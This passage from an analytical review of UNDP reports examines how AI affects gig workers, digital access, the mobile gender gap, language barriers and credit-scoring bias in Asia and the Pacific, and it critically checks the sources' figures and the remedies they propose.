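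The authors also interviewed a handful of gig workers and 12 experts. Some workers reported less demand for simple projects, while others found AI useful for brainstorming, writing proposals and communicating with foreign clients. From these answers, the authors conclude that AI tends to replace gig workers on simple tasks it does well, such as routine advertising copy, and to help them with complex ones, such as product design. That is plausible, but the sample is tiny, and all the workers were between 20 and 30 and comfortable with technology.

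Ahmed (2026) is more confident in *Harnessing the Gig Economy*, UNDP's later policy paper, citing the main report for the view that online gig workers face a greater risk of displacement than drivers, couriers and others who work in person. The ranking makes sense, since AI can write product descriptions but can't yet deliver meals. However, the background paper doesn't establish how large the risk is.

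Gig workers have little protection if they lose work. Most count as self-employed, so their work usually comes without paid leave, health insurance or a pension. About half of those on online platforms earn less than two dollars an hour. AI creates some new gigs, such as labelling data to train models, but Ahmed warns that these are often badly paid and can involve looking at disturbing material.

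### Training, protection and how to pay for them

At the Bangkok launch, Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Digital Futures Lab in India, argued that AI is removing the entry-level jobs where people learn a profession. According to UNDP, Aneja called for better labour market information, new strategies for creating jobs, a different approach to skills and apprenticeships, and wider social protection.

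Apprenticeships fit the evidence better than most retraining. If employers want fewer beginners because AI can reproduce what is in the textbooks, another course based on textbooks won't help much. Beginners need the knowledge that comes from doing the job. But a firm that trains a beginner bears the cost, and a competitor can then hire the trained worker. Oh proposes that South Korea subsidise training and mentoring inside companies, instead of just paying them to hire young people. Oh also questions whether tax breaks for technology encourage firms to automate work even when that does little for productivity.

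Natarajan and colleagues recommend subsidised retraining with certificates that employers across the country recognise. They cite Indonesia's Kartu Prakerja programme, which trains existing workers as well as young people without formal education and now offers courses in AI. None of the gig workers they interviewed had received any formal training in AI, so such training is needed, though the certificates will only be useful if employers are hiring.

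South Korea can afford to experiment with subsidies. Viet Nam and the Philippines have less money to support displaced workers, and would face a difficult choice between retraining call-centre agents and funding basic protection for everyone. Retraining would direct public money to people who earn more than most of their compatriots. Basic protection would reach farm and street workers first, but would pay an agent who loses a good job much less than the lost salary.

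Governments can limit the cost to their budgets by making platforms pay. Since January 2025, Singapore has required platforms to contribute to gig workers' retirement, housing and healthcare savings and to compensate workers for injuries. The Indian state of Karnataka charges platforms a welfare fee of 1 to 5 percent of each payout. Such schemes work best for drivers and couriers, whose platforms operate locally. India has barely begun to consider protection for online gig workers, according to Natarajan and colleagues. A state government would find it harder to collect a fee when both the platform and the client are abroad.

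## Who cannot reach AI, or is missing from the data behind it?

Clerks, graduates and online gig workers usually have a computer and know how to use it, which is partly why AI can change their work so quickly. Most people in Asia and the Pacific have less access to the technology. To use an AI tool, a person needs a network connection, a device and the skill to operate it, and the tool must work in a language they understand. If the tool makes predictions about people, its developers also need data about people like that person.

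### Online without using AI

Most people in Asia-Pacific who don't use AI appear to be online already, so connection is probably not the main problem. According to UNDP, about a quarter of the region's people are offline. Davies, in *AI race is faster than countries can adapt*, adds that only 14 percent use AI tools, which leaves 3.7 billion who do not. If those 3.7 billion are the other 86 percent, the region has about 4.3 billion people, of whom about 1.1 billion are offline. The other 2.6 billion non-users are online, more than twice the number offline.

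The 14 percent dates from 2025 and is probably too low by now, but that hardly matters for the comparison. As long as a quarter of the region is offline, people who are online but don't use AI will be the larger group until half the population uses it. Not all of these online non-users face a barrier, since some have presumably tried a chatbot and found no use for it.

Connection is still the main obstacle in some places. In a chapter of UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence Background Papers* (2025), Zheng Liang and colleagues put internet use at around 85 percent in Hangzhou, Shanghai and Beijing, where fixed broadband often exceeds 220 megabits per second. In many rural areas of western provinces such as Gansu and Yunnan, fewer than 65 percent of people are online and average speeds are below 50 megabits per second. Those speeds are easily enough for a chatbot, and a clinic there may be held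 back more by having few specialists to act on what a diagnostic system finds.

### Skills in the city and the countryside

About a quarter of the region's city dwellers can do a basic spreadsheet calculation, according to Schellekens, and fewer than a fifth of rural people can. The shortage in both places is much larger than the difference between them, so even if rural areas matched the cities, about three quarters of the region's people would still lack the skill.

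The chart behind these figures uses data from the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU's standard skills indicator is based on surveys that ask people whether they have used a spreadsheet formula in the past three months. This measures recent use rather than ability, so a retired accountant could count as unskilled. The indicator also covers only countries whose surveys include the question, so an average for Asia and the Pacific may leave out much of the region.

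Schellekens's January article then applies the figure too broadly, describing fewer than 20 percent of rural residents as capable of "basic digital tasks". Spreadsheet skills are a reasonable guide to who could do office work, but a poor guide to who could ask a phone a question aloud. In Pakistan, 68 percent of the women who use mobile internet make video calls on it every week, which doesn't require knowing how to use a spreadsheet.

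### Women, phones and the internet

GSMA, the industry body for mobile operators, measures how much less likely women are than men to own a phone or use mobile internet. In low- and middle-income countries, 74 percent of men and 65 percent of women use mobile internet. The nine-point difference is 12 percent of the men's rate, so the relative gender gap is 12 percent. The same nine points would make a wider gap in a country where fewer people are online. If 20 percent of men and 11 percent of women used mobile internet, the gap would be 45 percent.

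The figures below come from three sources. GSMA's annual *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025) covers 2024, and its *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) covers 2025. *Pakistan’s mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* (Hussain, 2026) is a Pakistani business magazine's article about the 2026 report.

| Relative gender gap | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile internet use, low- and middle-income countries | 14% | 12% | GSMA |
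| Mobile internet use, South Asia | 32% | 25% | GSMA |
| Mobile internet use, Pakistan | 25% | 8% | Hussain |
| Phone ownership, South Asia | 18% | 15% | GSMA |
| Phone ownership, Pakistan | 37% | 27% | Hussain |
| Smartphone ownership, low- and middle-income countries | 14% | 13% | GSMA |
| Smartphone ownership, Pakistan | 48% | 30% | Hussain |

UNDP's best-known figure on this subject is that South Asian women are "up to 40%" less likely than men to own a smartphone. Pakistan's gap was larger than that in 2024 and smaller in 2025. Another South Asian country may still have a 40 percent gap, but a maximum is a poor measure of the region as a whole. UN DESA omits "up to", which presents the maximum as an average. The 25 percent gender gap in internet use would be a better figure for South Asia, and it is more relevant to AI. The equivalent gap in East Asia and the Pacific is only 4 percent.

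South Asia's gender gap in mobile internet use narrowed from 32 to 25 percent, more because the figure for men fell than because the figure for women rose. The share of women using mobile internet went from 49 percent in the first report to 51 percent in the second, while the share of men, calculated from the gaps, went from about 72 percent to 68. Men's use probably didn't fall. GSMA models these numbers from surveys and revises them (its figures for 2017 also changed between the two reports), so comparing one year's report with the next is risky. The number of South Asian women not using mobile internet is 330 million in both reports. The longer trend is much clearer, because only 17 percent of South Asian women used mobile internet in 2017.

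The fall in Pakistan's gap to 8 percent needs similar caution. GSMA surveys around 1,000 adults in most countries. With 500 women and 500 men, chance could move the difference by about six percentage points in either direction, and the difference in Pakistan is five points (53 percent of women against 58 percent of men). The gap very likely did narrow, but another survey could easily put it at 15 percent.

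Even people who go online may not own the phone they use. Among Pakistani women who use mobile internet, 28 percent borrow a phone because they don't own one that can connect, compared with 4 percent of men. Of the women with their own device, 94 percent go online every day, but only 48 percent of the borrowers do. Borrowers also have less privacy. Bangladesh has an AI service, SuSastho.AI, that gives confidential advice on sensitive health matters. It could be especially useful to young women who are embarrassed to ask in person, but it is less confidential when they have to use someone else's phone.

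GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) reports that the gender gap in internet use tends to be two to three times wider in rural areas than in cities. This gives some support, at least on access, to UNDP's picture of a young rural woman who faces several divides at once.

### Tools that people can understand

Papua New Guinea has more than 800 languages and Indonesia more than 700. *Seeing the Unseen*, a UNDP background paper by two MIT researchers (Tucker and Clement, 2025), points out that a country's common language leaves far more digital records than its minority languages. AI systems therefore learn more about the people who speak the common language. An AI tool may both fail to understand someone who knows only a minority language and make poor predictions about them.

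Liang and colleagues give several cases of people who could reach a service but not use it. When Malaysia introduced AI into its social security system, many poorer people, particularly in the states of Sabah and Sarawak, found it hard to claim unemployment benefits because they didn't know the system's language or how it worked. In Bangladesh, AI platforms offered precise farming advice, but many farmers could not interpret it and went on relying on word of mouth. Older people have had similar trouble in South Korea and Singapore, which are rich and among the best-connected countries in the world. Older South Koreans have struggled to register on the government's AI-enabled app, which has delayed some pensions, and many older Singaporeans depend on relatives to use digital services.

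Voice tools could greatly help people who can't read. India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, is adding voice interaction in Hindi, English and other languages. But a voice tool has to recognise the language being spoken, and developers have the least speech to train on in the languages whose speakers are most likely to need these tools.

### How missing data becomes exclusion

AI can affect people who never use it, most clearly when they apply for credit. A lender's model learns from past borrowers which details went with repayment. Suppose most of those borrowers were salaried men in a city, and the ones with a steady monthly income repaid. The model will then treat that kind of income as a sign of safety. A rice farmer who earns nearly everything at two harvests a year will look like a man who has lost his job, however reliably farmers repay. The lender turns the farmer down and never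 finds out whether he would have repaid, so the next version of the model learns from the same sort of borrower as the last one.

Other applicants have no record for the model to use. When a woman borrows her husband's phone, her payments may be recorded in his name. In Pakistan, 11 percent of women who use mobile internet bank online or use mobile money every week, compared with 30 percent of men, so there is less data about women. Tucker and Clement call such gaps "data deserts" and the result "algorithmic exclusion".

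Leaving gender out of the model doesn't solve this. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) describes how lenders have long done so to comply with anti-discrimination law, and cites research in which women received lower scores than men with identical risk profiles, which it calls a mispricing of risk. One reason is that a model without gender can't account for differences in how reliably men and women repay. If women repaid 96 percent of loans and men with the same income and history repaid 90 percent, the model would give everyone a score somewhere in between, which would be too low for the women. These figures are invented, but CGAP's *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring*, a guide for lenders, reports that women often do repay better than men and yet face higher barriers to approval.

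According to Davies, the UNDP report goes further and says that credit models trained mainly on urban male borrowers "have misclassified" women entrepreneurs and rural farmers as high-risk. Davies cites no study for this, and neither do Tucker and Clement, who discuss credit at length. Muthukrishna and Rahwan, in another of the background papers, write only that a lending algorithm "could" end up refusing whole neighbourhoods. The wider literature is also thin. FinDev Gateway's *Algorithmic Bias, Financial Inclusion, and Gender* (2021) describes itself as "part thought experiment and part primer". A study by Women's World Banking, a non-profit that promotes finance for women, concluded that credit algorithms often favour men, but according to ThePrint, the researchers based this on interviews with people in the industry and a review of the data that lenders collect. They did not measure how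 many good borrowers the algorithms rejected.

The region has at least one counter-example. Women's World Banking's *In a world of gender bias, Lendingkart's AI-based credit model stands apart* reports that the scoring model of Lendingkart, an Indian online lender, does not differentiate between men and women. However, Women's World Banking's *Four Ways Financial Services Providers Can Build Gender-Fair Lending Portfolios* reports that fewer than 10 percent of Lendingkart's applicants are women. Lendingkart will therefore still lend overwhelmingly to men even if its model treats every applicant fairly.

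The mechanism UNDP describes is plausible, and there is decent evidence that credit scoring can treat women unfairly. But if the claim is about what AI lenders in Asia have already done to women and farmers, it needs a source.

Missing data matters less when AI can measure a person on the spot. Tucker and Clement give the example of a device that photographs the retina and checks it for damage from diabetes within a minute. The patient needs no financial history, phone or digital identity. But developers trained one such device on British and American data and another on data from Singaporeans, and the devices may be less accurate for other groups. If health services then hesitate to use them on those groups, nobody collects the images that would improve them. The devices are also meant for people who know they have diabetes, and in Southeast Asia more than half of cases are undiagnosed.

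### Who gained in Mongolia and Viet Nam

UNDP also reports that AI has helped some people reach services. According to its overview page, AI credit scoring in Mongolia has enabled more than $70 million in "micro-loans" to nearly 4,000 businesses. The page doesn't name the lender, but the figures closely match those of LendMN, a digital lender. CFOtech Asia reports that LendMN has lent over $70 million in total, including $60 million in collateral-free loans to 3,800 small business owners. UNDP seems to have attributed the full $70 million to the small business owners alone.

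A loan without collateral is a real gain for a business that a bank would turn away. But the average is nearly $16,000 per owner, which is a lot for a micro-loan, though some owners may have borrowed several times. The product also receives 630 applications a day through the company's app, so it gets more applications in a week than the 3,800 borrowers it has had in total. Some people apply repeatedly and others drop out, but most applicants seem to get nothing. IFC, the World Bank Group's private investment arm, puts LendMN's registered users at 1.3 million, over 80 percent of Mongolia's economically active population, so nearly everyone can apply. None of these figures shows how many of the borrowers are women or live outside the capital.

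Altiorem's *Cracking the credit code*, a summary of an IFC report, credits Kaleidofin, a company in India, with helping to arrange over seven million loans, largely to women. Lending that uses new kinds of data can reach women when a company sets out to reach them.

The Vietnamese example is weaker. According to UNDP's page, digital tools reach about 39 million farmers with "real-time data and traceability". Viet Nam has roughly 100 million people, and far fewer than 39 million of them work on farms, so the figure presumably counts household members or registrations. Tracing fruit from farm to shop also doesn't require AI. And a tool can reach farmers without helping them, as when the Bangladeshi farmers received advice they couldn't read. A Vietnamese app that diagnoses dragon fruit diseases is a better example of what AI could do for smallholders, but it helps only those with a suitable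 phone.

### Testing the remedies

Schellekens proposes making devices and connections more affordable, building AI that works offline, auditing for bias, and tracking results by group. Schellekens also cites the One Laptop per Child project, which gave cheap laptops to schoolchildren in developing countries. Without trained teachers, good local material and reliable connections, the laptops often went unused or were misused. So a remedy should deal with whatever stops people from using the technology once they have it.

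Cheaper phones alone do badly on this test. Hussain reports that when Pakistani women who have heard of mobile internet but don't use it were asked to name every barrier, 57 percent mentioned difficulty with reading and writing, 47 percent the price of a handset and 36 percent their family's disapproval. A subsidy would help with the price, but it wouldn't teach anyone to read or change a family's mind. Phones do differ somewhat from the laptops, because people want them for their own reasons, and women's internet use in South Asia has tripled since 2017 as phones have spread. Helping women get phones is worthwhile even if they never use AI on them.

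Offline tools do better, particularly when someone is there to help people use them. Global Issues' *Millions of jobs at risk in Asia-Pacific as AI adoption surges* (2025) describes simple voice tools that health workers and farmers in countries such as Cambodia and Papua New Guinea could use even when the internet is down. In Bhutan, farmers without smartphones get AI-based advice through local agricultural centres, according to Muthukrishna and Rahwan. The farmers don't need a device, digital skills or a second language because someone at the centre has them. This is probably the most promising of UNDP's ideas for the poorest places, but it depends on having enough staff. Many of Bhutan's rural health posts at first lacked the trained staff or the connectivity to use AI screening for tuberculosis.

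*Making Data Work for Women* describes a scorecard from Women's World Banking and the University of Zurich that lenders can use to check how they treat women. It comes with free software for detecting bias among rejected applicants. The team also built a fairer algorithm for the lender that rejected the highest proportion of women. But these tests cover only people who applied, so they would detect little wrong at a company like Lendingkart, where most of the missing women never apply.

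Tracking by group can catch this if it includes everyone who might have applied. Schellekens wants governments to monitor access, use, failures and appeals by group and, in lending, prices and complaints as well. But a lender can't compare women with men unless it records gender, which many lenders leave out in the name of fairness. The sensible compromise is to keep gender out of individual decisions where the law requires that, and use it afterwards to check the results.

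Collecting more data also carries risks. Tucker and Clement warn that a profile linking someone's identity number to their medical records, phone and purchases threatens privacy and is a target for hackers, and that some minorities may prefer to stay out of official systems. A government shouldn't make people choose between being watched and being refused. Most lenders could do the check less intrusively. LendMN could answer the main question about its own loans with four numbers for women and men, in the capital and outside it: how many applied, how many it approved, what borrowers paid and how many repaid.
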